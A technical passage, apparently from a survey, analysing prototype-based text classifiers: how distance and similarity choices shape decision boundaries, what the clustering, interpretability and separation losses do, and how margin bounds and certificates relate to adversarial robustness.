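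In practice, the difference may be small. If a text's squared distances are 95, 100 and 105, the plain distances are about 9.75, 10.00 and 10.25. These are almost evenly spaced, so normalising them gives nearly the same result as normalising the squares. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) note in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that in a space with enough dimensions, all points are far apart and the distances become less informative. A flattened grid has many thousands of dimensions, so ProtoTEx may well have almost flat boundaries. Anyone with the trained model could check by measuring how much each text's distances vary.

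### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity looks like a bigger change than it is. Li and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{e \cdot p_k}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert p_k \rVert}$$

A head that scores classes by cosine similarity is a linear layer without a bias, with every logit divided by the length of the embedding. That length acts as another temperature, so it doesn't change the predicted class. Cosine similarity alone therefore produces linear boundaries that pass through the origin, not curved ones.

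A prototype head can draw different class boundaries from a softmax head if it uses cosine distance, which is usually one minus the similarity. Multiplying the constant one by the weights gives each class a different bias, and the boundary becomes a cone around an axis through the origin. Normalising the distances across prototypes removes the constant and makes the boundary flat, as it is in a softmax head. Sourati and colleagues tested both Euclidean and cosine distance because they expected the choice to affect robustness, but if the head has no bias term, normalisation would make the boundaries flat for both cosine and squared Euclidean distance.

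### Similarities that fade with distance

The boundary changes more when a prototype affects mainly the texts near it. Xie and colleagues achieve this by inverting the distance. The image model ProtoPNet converts the squared distance $d$ with a logarithm. Li and colleagues give its formula as

$$\log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The similarity is large at the prototype, about 0.69 at $d = 1$ and only 0.01 at $d = 100$. Exponential similarities such as $\exp(-d/\sigma)$ fade even faster.

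These are radial basis functions, which depend only on the distance from a centre. A linear layer on top of them makes a radial basis function network, a classifier from the 1980s. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) show that most prototype models for images have heads of this kind, and trace the use of such heads on deep networks back to LeNet-5 in 1998. Squared distance also depends only on the distance from a centre, but it is the exception because a weighted sum of squared distances simplifies to the equation of a single sphere.

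With the exponential version and $\sigma = 1$, giving each prototype a weight of one for its own class is enough to solve the task with four prototypes. The logit gaps at the four positions are then about 0.98, −0.96, 0.96 and −0.98. The head can enclose separate groups of texts from the same class, which neither a hyperplane nor a sphere can do in general.

The width $\sigma$ controls how far the boundary departs from a single sphere or hyperplane. When $\sigma$ is much larger than all the squared distances, $\exp(-d/\sigma)$ is close to $1 - d/\sigma$, and the boundary is nearly a single sphere or hyperplane. The larger constant that Wen and Rezapour suggested for robustness would therefore also make their model's boundaries more like those of a softmax head.

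Similarities that fade with distance also cast doubt on the link that Xie and colleagues drew between Proto-lm's accuracy plateau and the 1,024 entries of its embedding. With squared distances, prototypes beyond the first 1,026 cannot make new boundaries possible, but with inverted distances every additional prototype can add a new bump or dent to the boundary. Accuracy more likely levelled off because those tasks did not need more complicated boundaries.

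A Gaussian prototype has its own width in each direction. If each class has one such prototype and uses its log density as the logit, the class boundaries can be ellipsoids or other quadratic surfaces when the widths differ between classes. When all classes share the same widths, the quadratic terms cancel and the boundaries are hyperplanes, as with ordinary prototypes. Of the 14 models Li and colleagues compare, only two use Gaussian prototypes and eight use Euclidean ones.

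### Choosing the nearest prototype

Some models have no linear layer and assign each input the class of its nearest prototype. Squaring the distances doesn't change which prototype is nearest, so it doesn't affect the predictions. The points nearest to each prototype form a region with flat sides, and the region of a class is the union of its prototypes' regions. In the task with four prototypes, this rule places boundaries at 1, 3 and 5 on the line, which solves the task. With one prototype per class, it makes the same predictions as the linear head derived at the start.

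Saralajew and colleagues prefer this rule for readability because the most similar prototype always determines the class, which a linear layer does not guarantee. The rule's boundaries fall between the two extremes because it can represent complicated class regions but behaves like an ordinary linear head close to most points on a boundary.

### Two prototypes and nine classes

Sourati and colleagues trained heads with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 prototypes, and one of their datasets, DBPedia, has nine classes of Wikipedia articles. With two prototypes, the squared distances leave only one direction after centring, the line through the prototypes. Nine classes could occupy successive slices along that line if the head has a bias, but without one, only the two classes with the most extreme weights can be predicted.

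Full normalisation is even more restrictive. The mean of two numbers lies halfway between them, so the normalised distances are always $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. The head therefore has only two possible outputs, whether or not it squares the distances or includes a bias, and can predict at most two of the nine classes. If the classes were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 22%. The head's score would also stay constant until the nearer prototype changed, so a score-based attack could not use it to tell which edits were making progress.

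Raw distances avoid this limit. Even without a bias, the class can depend on the ratio between the two distances, and each of the nine classes can take its own range of that ratio. A DBPedia accuracy well above what predicting only two classes could achieve would therefore rule out full normalisation in a model with two prototypes. A third prototype also removes the limit for normalised squared distances, because nine classes can then divide a plane into wedges that meet at the point equally far from the three prototypes.

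### Losing track of how far away a text is

A text with squared distances of 2, 4 and 10 and another with 1,002, 1,004 and 1,010 have the same normalised distances, so they get the same probabilities. The second text may resemble nothing in the training data, but the head's output gives no sign of that. Other formulations respond differently as an embedding moves far away in a fixed direction:

| Input to the final layer | Boundary between two classes | Probabilities far from all prototypes |
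|---|---|---|
| Embedding (softmax head) | One hyperplane | Usually approach 0 or 1 |
| Raw squared distances | One sphere or hyperplane | Usually approach 0 or 1 |
| Normalised squared distances, no bias | One hyperplane | Level off at values that depend on the direction |
| Normalised plain distances, no bias | Curved, possibly in several pieces | Level off at values that depend on the direction |
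| Cosine similarities, no bias | One hyperplane through the origin | Level off at values that depend on the direction |
| Inverse, logarithmic or exponential similarities, no bias | Curved, possibly in several pieces | Approach equality between classes |

Only similarities that fall towards zero with distance from the prototypes make the head uncertain about unfamiliar texts. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved this for radial basis function networks in 2019, and Saralajew and colleagues use their result to explain why many prototype models are good at recognising images unlike their training data. PIPNet, an image model with a different kind of similarity, is also good at this, so similarity that falls with distance can't be the only possible cause.

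Normalisation therefore has a drawback that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary test texts. When an edit pushes an embedding far from every prototype, the large distance could be a useful warning, but the normalised head removes it from the score. A developer could still take the raw distances from an earlier step of the computation and send a text to a person when its smallest distance exceeds a threshold. This check would leave the class boundaries unchanged and would miss any edit that moves the embedding close to a prototype of the wrong class.

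## The clustering, interpretability and separation losses

The form of a prototype head limits which class boundaries it can draw, and training selects among them. In an ordinary classifier, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, measures only classification error. Prototype heads usually add terms that keep texts and prototypes close together, so that people can read the prototypes, and that stop the prototypes from duplicating each other. These terms could also affect robustness, because they change where the embeddings lie relative to the boundaries.

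### The full objective

Sourati and colleagues minimise a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_i + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s$$

The first term is cross-entropy, which ordinary heads also minimise. For each of the $N$ training texts, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \hat{y}_{y_j}(x_j)$$

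The clustering loss is the average distance from an embedding to its nearest prototype. The interpretability loss is the average distance from a prototype to its nearest training text:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_k d(e_j, p_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{Q} \min_j d(e_j, p_k)$$

The separation loss is the average distance between two prototypes. Its minus sign in the objective means that training increases it:

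$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{2}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{k<l} d(p_k, p_l)$$

The published formula sums over all $k \neq l$, which counts every pair twice. It also sums the cross-entropy over texts but averages the other terms, so their balance would depend on the batch size. Code usually averages the cross-entropy too, as do the examples below.

The weights $\lambda_c$, $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of each extra term. Sourati and colleagues tried 0, which removes a term; 0.9, which had worked well in earlier research; and 10, which lets the term dominate.

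The clustering and interpretability losses both reduce distances between texts and prototypes, but they correct different problems. A prototype far from all the texts has no effect on the clustering loss, because every text has a nearer prototype. The interpretability loss moves such a prototype closer to the data. A text far from every prototype raises the clustering loss, but it doesn't affect the interpretability loss as long as each prototype has some other text nearby.

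### Four texts and two prototypes

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers. Class A has texts at 0 and 4 and a prototype at 1, and class B has texts at 5 and 9 and a prototype at 6. The squared distances are:

| Text | Class | To A's prototype (at 1) | To B's prototype (at 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 36 |
| 4 | A | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | B | 64 | 9 |

The clustering loss averages the smaller number in each row, which gives (1 + 4 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.75. The nearest text to each prototype is one unit away, so the interpretability loss is 1. The prototypes are five units apart, so the separation loss is 25.

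For the cross-entropy, let each class's logit be the negative squared distance to its own prototype. The text at 4 gets logits of −9 for A and −4 for B, so the model gives the correct class, A, a probability of only 0.7%. This text contributes 5.0 to the cross-entropy and the others almost nothing, for an average of 1.25. With all three weights at 0.9, the total loss is 1.25 + 3.38 + 0.90 − 22.50, or about −17, because the separation term is much larger than the other three combined.

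The terms also conflict on the misclassified text. Its nearest prototype belongs to class B, and this clustering loss ignores labels, so it pulls the text towards 6 while the cross-entropy pulls it towards 1. The strength of each pull, measured by the term's derivative, is 2.5 for the cross-entropy. For the clustering loss, it is 0.9 at a weight of 0.9 and 10 at a weight of 10. At the higher weight, training would move the text further into the wrong class. Sourati and colleagues found that strict clustering made their models easier to attack, and this may be one reason why.

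Other systems avoid the conflict by counting only the prototypes of the text's own class. The clustering loss in the example then becomes (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and it pulls the text at 4 towards 1.

### Whether the texts or the prototypes move

Moving either a text or a prototype can reduce the distance between them. With squared distances, the clustering loss moves each prototype towards the average of the texts nearest to it, as in the k-means algorithm, and moves those texts towards the prototype. The training setup determines whether the texts or the prototypes move more.

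*This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) freezes the whole encoder, so the embeddings stay fixed. The losses can change only the prototypes and a set of learned weights that make some entries of the embedding count more than others.

Proto-lm, by Xie and colleagues, seems to be close to the other extreme. Its prototypes start at random values between 0 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.000003. Training for 40 passes over the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, in batches of 128, takes about 7,800 steps. The training algorithm, Adam, changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. If that rate also applied to the prototypes, each of their entries could move by only about 0.02 over the whole of training. The losses would then mainly have trained the encoder to place texts near almost fixed random points.

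In ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues control whether prototypes move towards texts or texts towards prototypes by alternating between two kinds of update. The first holds the encoder fixed and uses the interpretability loss to move the prototypes towards training texts. The second holds the prototypes fixed and trains the encoder and the linear layer on cross-entropy and the clustering loss, so classification errors never move a prototype directly. Training also alternates between propaganda and ordinary sentences, and the clustering and interpretability losses compare each text only with the prototypes of its own class.

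The interpretability loss does not prevent two prototypes from moving to the same text. This is consistent with the crowding that Das and colleagues saw until they introduced distance normalisation.

Their alternating procedure normalises distances inside these losses as well as in the forward pass, so the clustering loss is now low when one prototype is much closer to the text than the others are, relative to the spread of the distances. If the normalisation covers all 20 prototypes, the lowest possible value for a text is $-\sqrt{19}$, or about −4.36. A squared distance of 1,000 to one prototype and 1,001 to each of the other 19 gives this minimum. The normalised loss therefore favours texts with one clearly nearest prototype, which probably helps to keep the prototypes distinct, but it doesn't require the text to be close to that prototype.

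### Two different losses called separation

In the main robustness study, the separation loss pushes prototypes apart, whether or not they belong to the same class. The loss doesn't include the text embeddings, so it doesn't directly move any text away from a boundary.

ProtoryNet has a milder version, which Hong and colleagues call the diversity loss. It depends only on the distance $d_{\min}$ between the two closest prototypes:

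$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(d_{\min} - \delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the minimum distance the developer wants, set to 1 in the experiments. The loss is 0.73 when the two prototypes coincide, 0.5 when they are one unit apart and 0.02 at five units. It can't fall below zero, so pushing the prototypes further apart soon reduces it very little.

The separation loss in ProtoPNet, the image model, instead pushes embeddings away from the prototypes of other classes. For a text with a single embedding, the corresponding quantity is

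$$\mathcal{L}_{sep} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_{k:\, \mathrm{class}(k) \neq y_j} d(e_j, p_k)$$

and training again increases it. In the example, it is (36 + 4 + 16 + 64)/4 = 30. Li and colleagues use ProtoPNet's weights of 0.8 for clustering and 0.08 for separation, so the push is much weaker than the pull.

This version is more relevant to classification errors, but with squared distances it pushes hardest on the texts that need it least, those already far from the other class's prototype. The text at 9 is eight units from A's prototype and the misclassified text at 4 is two units from B's, so the loss pushes the text at 9 four times as hard. Li and colleagues write the loss with similarities instead of distances. With ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity, which changes fastest near a prototype, the loss would push the misclassified text about 50 times as hard as the text at 9.

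Proto-Trex uses both kinds of separation. Friedrich and colleagues use "diversity" for pushing prototypes apart and "separation" for the push away from other classes' prototypes. Fanconi and colleagues, who reused these losses, report that the printed formulas contain mistakes but the code is correct. For example, the printed clustering loss selects the least similar prototype of the text's class instead of the most similar.

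The table compares the terms under common names. ProtoTEx appears in its alternating version.

| System | Pulls texts to prototypes | Pulls prototypes to texts | Pushes prototypes apart | Pushes texts from other classes' prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main robustness study | Nearest, any class | Yes | Yes, all pairs | No |
| ProtoTEx | Nearest, own class | Yes | No | No |
| ProtoryNet | Nearest, any class | No | Yes, closest pair | No |
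| ProtoPNet | Nearest, own class | No | No | Yes, nearest |
| Proto-Trex | Nearest, own class | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearest |
| Proto-lm | $K$ farthest, own class | No | No | Yes, $K$ nearest |

### Proto-lm and the farthest prototypes

Most systems pull a text towards the nearest prototype of its class. Proto-lm pulls it towards the $K$ farthest. For a text with embedding $e$, let $F$ be the $K$ farthest prototypes of its own class and $G$ the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. Xie and colleagues define

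$$\mathcal{L}_{coh} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in F} \lVert e - p_k \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sep} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in G} \lVert e - p_k \rVert^2$$

and minimise $\lambda_0 \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{coh} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{sep}$, with weights that add up to one. They call the first of the new terms the cohesion loss. The minus sign is already part of their separation loss.

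The cohesion and clustering losses favour opposite arrangements of the prototypes. Suppose class A has two prototypes, placed on its texts at 0 and 4. The clustering loss is zero, but with $K = 1$ the cohesion loss is 16, because each text is four units from its farther prototype. If both prototypes move to 2, the clustering loss rises to 4 and the cohesion loss falls to 4.

More generally, for fixed embeddings and any $K$, the cohesion loss on its own is lowest when all the prototypes of a class sit at the mean of its texts. This is because the average squared distance to the $K$ farthest prototypes is at least as large as the average over all prototypes of the class, and that average falls if the prototypes all move to their common mean.

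Xie and colleagues nevertheless present $K$ as a way to keep prototypes diverse. They tested seven values from 1 to 500 on SST-2 and IMDB, with 500 prototypes per class, and counted a prototype as unique if no other prototype had the same nearest training text. The share of unique prototypes was highest at $K = 1$ and dropped considerably as $K$ grew, while accuracy rose slightly. With a small $K$, each text pulls on only a few prototypes at a time, which weakens the tendency to collapse. At $K = 500$, every text pulls on every prototype of its class. The cohesion loss itself doesn't create diversity, so the unique prototypes at $K = 1$ may be due more to their random starting positions.

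### Lower losses without better separation

A model can lower the clustering loss just by shrinking the whole space, so a low loss doesn't necessarily mean that classes are compact and well separated. This follows from the formulas, not from a published experiment. If every embedding and prototype in the example is ten times smaller, all squared distances fall by a factor of 100, and the clustering loss drops from 3.75 to 0.0375.

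Shrinking the encoder's output tenfold doesn't make the classifier harder to fool. The boundary between the classes moves from 3.5 to 0.35, and so does the margin of the text at 0, which is how far its embedding can move before the predicted class changes. The margin is still 70% of the distance between the prototypes. Any edit now moves the embedding a tenth as far, so the same edits succeed. Normalised distances don't change, and if the head uses raw squared distances, multiplying its weights by 100 gives the same probabilities as before.

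An encoder with a trainable last layer could do this, since BERT's last layer includes a learned scale, though a small learning rate would slow the change. Fanconi and colleagues prevent it by freezing the encoder. Using cosine distance, which ignores vector length, or normalising the distances inside the losses would also prevent it.

A strong separation term has the opposite effect. With weights of 0.9, the three extra terms in the example add up to about −18.2. Doubling all the positions multiplies each term by four, so their sum falls to −72.9. The relative margins again stay the same.

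Moving prototypes away from the data can also lower the loss. If one of $Q$ prototypes moves a large distance $t$ away, the interpretability loss rises by about $t^2/Q$ and the separation loss by about $2t^2/Q$. The clustering loss stops changing once every text is closer to some other prototype. The linear layer can give the distant prototype a weight of zero, which keeps the cross-entropy finite. The total therefore falls without limit whenever $\lambda_s$ is more than half of $\lambda_i$, as it is when all the loss weights are 0.9. The same threshold applies to unsquared Euclidean distances. Cosine distance prevents this unlimited fall because it cannot exceed 2.

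Such an objective has no minimum, but training stops after a limited number of steps, so published models didn't necessarily end up with distant prototypes. Hong and colleagues did see prototypes drift away from the sentences when they trained ProtoryNet with only its accuracy and diversity terms. To prevent this, they added a clustering loss, which they call prototypicality. Even so, many prototypes were never the closest match for any validation sentence. Hong and colleagues suggest that the diversity loss had pushed the redundant ones away from the data.

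ProtoPNet's separation loss is less open to this problem because it counts only the nearest prototype of another class. Moving one prototype away from the texts doesn't lower the loss if another remains nearby. Moving all of a class's prototypes away would raise the clustering loss for that class's texts. With two equally common classes and weights of 0.8 for clustering and 0.08 for separation, the weighted increase in clustering loss would be about ten times the weighted decrease in separation loss.

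Proto-lm gives the pull and the push equal weight, so the rise in the cohesion loss no longer outweighs the fall in the separation loss. In the example, the two losses average 5 and −30, for a sum of −25. Moving A's prototype from 1 to −9 and B's from 6 to 16 lowers the sum to −125, even though both prototypes are now farther from their own texts. Each further step in the same directions lowers it again. In practice, Proto-lm's very small training steps probably keep its prototypes from drifting away like this.

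### Projecting a prototype onto a training text

A prototype is a vector that usually doesn't match the embedding of any real text. To show it to a person, developers find the nearest training text, a step called projection. Some systems use this text only as a label, while others replace the prototype with the text's embedding.

Xie and colleagues label each prototype with the nearest training text from its own class. The prototype doesn't move, so the model's predictions don't change. In the example, A's prototype at 1 would get the text at 0 as its label. The label is an approximation, and its quality depends on how far the prototype is from the text.

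Replacing the prototypes makes the explanation exact but changes the classifier. In the example, moving the prototypes from 1 to 0 and from 6 to 5 shifts the boundary from 3.5 to 2.5, so a new text at 3 switches from A to B. Friedrich and colleagues therefore retrain the linear layer after replacing the prototypes in the whole-text version of Proto-Trex.

If the encoder keeps training after a prototype is replaced with a text's embedding, that embedding changes and the two no longer match, so a single early replacement isn't enough. Hong and colleagues repeat this replacement, called projection, every 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Fanconi and colleagues train for 100 epochs and project every fifth epoch in the second half. For the last three epochs, they keep the prototypes fixed on training texts and train only the linear layer.

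Projection can partly replace an interpretability loss, as it does in ProtoPNet and ProtoryNet. Proto-lm uses neither, yet Xie and colleagues found its prototypes about as close to their nearest texts as those from ProtoTEx's training procedure, and much closer than those trained with ProtoPNet's losses. Cohesion could explain this, because if a class's texts and prototypes all gather in one small region, every prototype has a text nearby.

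### Training with some terms weakened or removed

Xie and colleagues varied the weight of the cross-entropy loss in Proto-lm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and divided the rest equally between the cohesion and separation losses. On IMDB, with 1,400 prototypes, accuracy was highest at 0.3. With no cross-entropy, the prototypes did not help with classification. Above 0.3, accuracy fell and the prototypes closest to a review became less relevant to it. The best weight was also 0.3 on RTE, but it was 0.2 on three other tasks and 0.1 on the remaining two, QNLI and MNLI.

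Squared distances in a 1,024-dimensional space can be in the hundreds, while the cross-entropy of a fairly accurate classifier is below one, so a weight of 0.3 doesn't make cross-entropy 30% of the training signal. The result still suggests that the extra terms helped Proto-lm both classify texts and explain its decisions. That would make sense if its prototypes hardly move, because the encoder would then need a strong pull to bring texts close to them.

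Fanconi and colleagues removed one term at a time from a model with a frozen BERT encoder and 20 prototypes. The task was to classify short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. To see how much each decision depended on a few prototypes, they also measured accuracy after removing the most influential ones:

| Loss | All prototypes (%) | Top one removed (%) | Top two removed (%) | Top three removed (%) |
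|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 82.5 | 80.2 | 62.2 | 27.9 |
| No clustering | 82.6 | 58.0 | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| No separation (texts from other classes' prototypes) | 83.4 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 23.1 |
| No interpretability | 83.0 | 82.7 | 78.8 | 57.2 |
| No diversity (between prototypes) | 82.4 | 80.2 | 56.5 | 25.1 |

With all prototypes kept, no single loss term clearly changed accuracy. The accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval for a similar model on this task is ±1.7 points. Accuracy on ordinary texts is therefore a poor measure of what these terms do.

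The differences between the models appear when prototypes are removed. Removing the top prototype lowered the full model's accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 25 points for the model without clustering and 16 for the one without separation. Both terms seem to spread the evidence over more prototypes. Fanconi and colleagues instead interpret the clustering result as a sign that the full model relies more on its top two prototypes. That interpretation contradicts their own results, since the full model kept 62% accuracy without those two and the model without clustering kept only 39%.

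This test removes the strongest evidence for the predicted class, so the remaining prototypes often favour the other class and accuracy can fall well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The interpretability loss had the opposite effect to clustering. Without this loss, the model still classified 57% of the reviews correctly after losing three prototypes, compared with 28% for the full model. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that the term is unnecessary and suggest a flaw in how the code applies it. The code looks for each prototype's nearest text only within the current batch of 128, so the loss pushes every prototype to be close to some text in every batch. Searching the whole training set, as the formula specifies, might not concentrate the decisions in the same way.

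These results come from a frozen encoder, so they show only how the losses affect the prototypes and the layers after the encoder. In the main robustness study, the last encoder layer is trainable, so the losses can also change how far an edit to the text moves the embedding.

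## The margin argument for robustness, premise by premise

Training pulls texts towards prototypes mainly so that people can read the model's decisions. The same pull underlies the usual argument that prototype heads resist adversarial edits:

1. The hyperplanes of a softmax head pass close to many training texts, so a slight movement of an embedding can change the class.
2. Training on distances to prototypes gathers each class into a compact group, which leaves wider margins.
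3. A small edit to a text moves its embedding only a little.
4. The embedding therefore stays on its own side of the boundary, and the class survives.

The conclusion holds whenever an edit moves the embedding by less than the margin, so even a wide margin does not help if edits move embeddings further than that. A separate claim is that several prototypes per class provide redundancy, because if an edit spoils the match with one, the others still support the class.

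### Softmax boundaries and compact classes

The claims about softmax boundaries and compact classes usually come from the 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. They argue that a softmax layer divides the whole embedding space among the known classes and only requires those classes to be linearly separable, so two examples of the same class can lie further apart than examples of two different classes. They support this with a plot of embeddings of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset.

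This is weak evidence about text encoders. Yang and colleagues used embeddings with only two dimensions to make them easy to plot, so ten classes had to fit in a plane. BERT-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, which leaves far more room between classes.

Cross-entropy does not favour boundaries close to the data either. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a hyperplane can separate two classes in a fixed embedding, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually finds the direction with the widest margin. But convergence is extremely slow, so a classifier trained for a few epochs may still have a boundary close to some texts.

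Replacing the softmax layer with prototypes doesn't solve the problem by itself. Yang and colleagues show that the boundary between two of their prototypes is also linear, and they describe such a framework as not robust. The plotted classes were spread out when they trained it on classification alone, and became compact only after they added a prototype loss, which pulls each embedding towards the nearest prototype of its own class.

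Compact classes are therefore an effect of the loss, and an ordinary classifier can use a similar loss. The centre loss, which face-recognition researchers introduced in 2016, pulls each embedding towards the centre of its class, while the classifier keeps its softmax layer.

Although their paper opens with adversarial examples, Yang and colleagues did not run a single adversarial attack. They tested robustness in three other ways, all with the two-entry embedding:

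- **Rejecting unfamiliar images.** They trained on digits and then added photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. With thresholds that accepted about 99% of the digits, the softmax network rejected 25% of the photographs. The prototype network rejected 99.99% when it used distance as its measure of confidence.
- **Adding a class.** They used the average embedding of a new class as its prototype, without retraining. Accuracy on the eleven classes was about 99.2%.
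- **Learning from few examples.** With 3% of the training digits, the prototype network reached 94.9% accuracy and the softmax network 50.8%.

These results are good evidence that the prototype loss produces compact classes, but much weaker evidence that it protects against attacks. A photograph is easy to tell apart from digits, while an adversarial edit starts from an ordinary text and changes as little of it as possible.

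A more recent experiment on images isolates the effect of the head. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained small networks, froze them and compared three heads on the same embeddings. The first was an ordinary softmax head, and the second was a linear support vector machine, trained explicitly for a wide margin. The third chose the class of the nearest prototype, with one prototype per class. All three heads therefore had flat boundaries and differed only in where those boundaries lay.

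The prototypes did better. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction, needed an average change of 1.57 against the prototype head and 0.91 against each of the other two. If wide margins in the embedding explained this advantage, the support vector machine should have shared it. Khan and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. One possible cause is that their support vector machine separates each class from all the others combined, which doesn't maximise the margin between individual pairs of classes. They also used a different loss to guide some of the attacks on the prototype head, which makes the comparison less direct.

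The advantage also has limits. Under projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps along the gradient, all three heads fell to nearly zero accuracy on MNIST once each pixel could change by 20% of its range. On Imagenette, a dataset of photographs in ten easily recognised classes, the softmax head's Carlini–Wagner figure was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another. The prototype head's figure of 0.39 lies between the two, so the ranking is uncertain.

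### How far an embedding can safely move

For a classifier that picks the class of the nearest prototype, a short proof gives a safe distance. Let $d_+$ be the distance from the embedding to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Suppose an edit moves the embedding by $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, no distance to a prototype can change by more than $\delta$. A correct prototype is therefore still within $d_+ + \delta$, and every wrong prototype is at least $d_- - \delta$ away. The class can't change as long as $d_+ + \delta < d_- - \delta$, which means

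$$\delta < \frac{d_- - d_+}{2}$$

The embedding can safely move by any amount less than half the gap between the two distances. The distances must be unsquared, because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality.

Take $e = (1, 1)$, with a correct prototype at $(0, 0)$ and a wrong one at $(4, 0)$. The distances are 1.41 and 3.16, so the class is safe for any movement below 0.87. The true margin is slightly larger. The boundary is the vertical line halfway between the prototypes, at 2 on the horizontal axis, so the embedding can move by 1 before it gets there. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the exact formula for two prototypes:

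$$\frac{d_-^2 - d_+^2}{2\,\lVert p_+ - p_- \rVert} = \frac{10 - 2}{2 \cdot 4} = 1$$

The exact margin equals the half-gap multiplied by $(d_+ + d_-)/\lVert p_+ - p_- \rVert$. This factor is 1 when the embedding lies on the line segment between the prototypes and grows as the embedding moves away from it. If the distances are 10 and 10.5 and the prototypes are 4 apart, the half-gap is 0.25 but the exact margin is 1.28. The half-gap can therefore badly understate the margin when embeddings lie far from all the prototypes, as they often do in high-dimensional spaces.

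Khan and colleagues suggest that the nearest-prototype rule is more robust because it has a margin of its own, which a softmax head lacks. But a softmax head has an exact margin too. Between classes A and B, it is

$$\frac{z_A - z_B}{\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert}$$

The softmax head with the same boundary as the two prototypes above has a logit gap of 8 and a weight difference of length 8, so its margin is also 1. A prototype head might place its boundary better, but being able to calculate its margin is not an advantage over a softmax head.

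Most text models feed the distances into a linear layer instead of choosing the nearest prototype, so the half-gap doesn't apply to them directly. If the layer uses plain distances without normalisation, the same reasoning gives a different bound. With $u_k$ again standing for the difference between the weights of classes A and B on prototype $k$, a movement of $\delta$ can change the logit gap by at most $\delta \sum_k |u_k|$. Class A therefore beats B as long as

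$$\delta < \frac{z_A - z_B}{\sum_k |u_k|}$$

With one prototype per class and weights of $-1$, this bound reduces to the half-gap. In the earlier example with four prototypes on a line, the text at 0 has a logit gap of 1 and the absolute weight differences add up to 3, so the bound is 0.33, although the true margin is 1. For normalised squared distances without a bias, the boundary is a hyperplane, so the exact formula for a softmax head applies with $a_c$ in place of $w_c$.

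### Certificates for prototype classifiers

A certificate turns such a bound into a proof for each test example. Certified accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof covers changes of a given size. Sascha Saralajew, Lars Holdijk and Thomas Villmann introduced the half-gap as a certificate for nearest-prototype classifiers in 2020. They used GLVQ (generalised learning vector quantisation), which trains prototypes to minimise $(d_+ - d_-)/(d_+ + d_-)$.

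Voráček and Hein proved that the half-gap is valid for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. They also computed exact margins, which takes about half a second per image even with 4,000 prototypes. On their own MNIST model, the half-gap averaged 0.39 and the exact margin 1.99. For the GLVQ model from 2020, the half-gap certified 34.4% of the test digits against changes of size 1.58, which is about as much as turning two and a half pixels from black to white. The exact calculation certified 67.1% for the same model.

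Their own classifier, PNPC, trains its prototypes to widen the margins directly. It certified 73.0% at the same size, compared with 62.8% for the best neural network with a deterministic guarantee in their comparison. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a probabilistic guarantee, did better than PNPC only at size 1.5 with less noise, where it certified 81.8% compared with PNPC's 75.5%. At that noise level, it certified nothing at size 2. With more noise, it did worse than PNPC at both sizes, certifying 44.9% at size 2 compared with PNPC's 56.1%.

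The radial basis function study by Saralajew and colleagues extends such proofs to similarities of the form $\exp(-d/\sigma)$. Its simplest case has non-negative weights that add up to one for each class. Let $s_c$ be the weighted sum of similarities for class $c$. Moving the embedding by $\delta$ can multiply or divide each similarity by at most $\exp(\delta/\sigma)$, so the correct class $y$ stays ahead of every other class $c$ if

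$$\delta < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{s_y}{s_c}$$

With one prototype per class, this is again the half-gap. Their Theorem 1 covers Classification-by-Components (CBC), a wider model that can also count the absence of a feature as evidence. Theorem 2 covers squared distances. Theorem 3 covers distances to a learned line or plane instead of a point, but its bound is half as large.

| Model | What it compares | Test images | Size of change | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
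|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ from 2020, half-gap | Pixels | MNIST | 1.58 | 95.8 | 34.4 |
| GLVQ from 2020, exact margin | Pixels | MNIST | 1.58 | 95.8 | 67.1 |
| PNPC, exact margin | Pixels | MNIST | 1.58 | 97.3 | 73.0 |
| GLVQ with two prototypes per class, half-gap | Pixels | MNIST | 1 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| CBC | Pixels | MNIST | 1 | 87.4 | 0.2 |
| CBC trained to increase its own bound | Pixels | MNIST | 1 | 87.8 | 15.2 |
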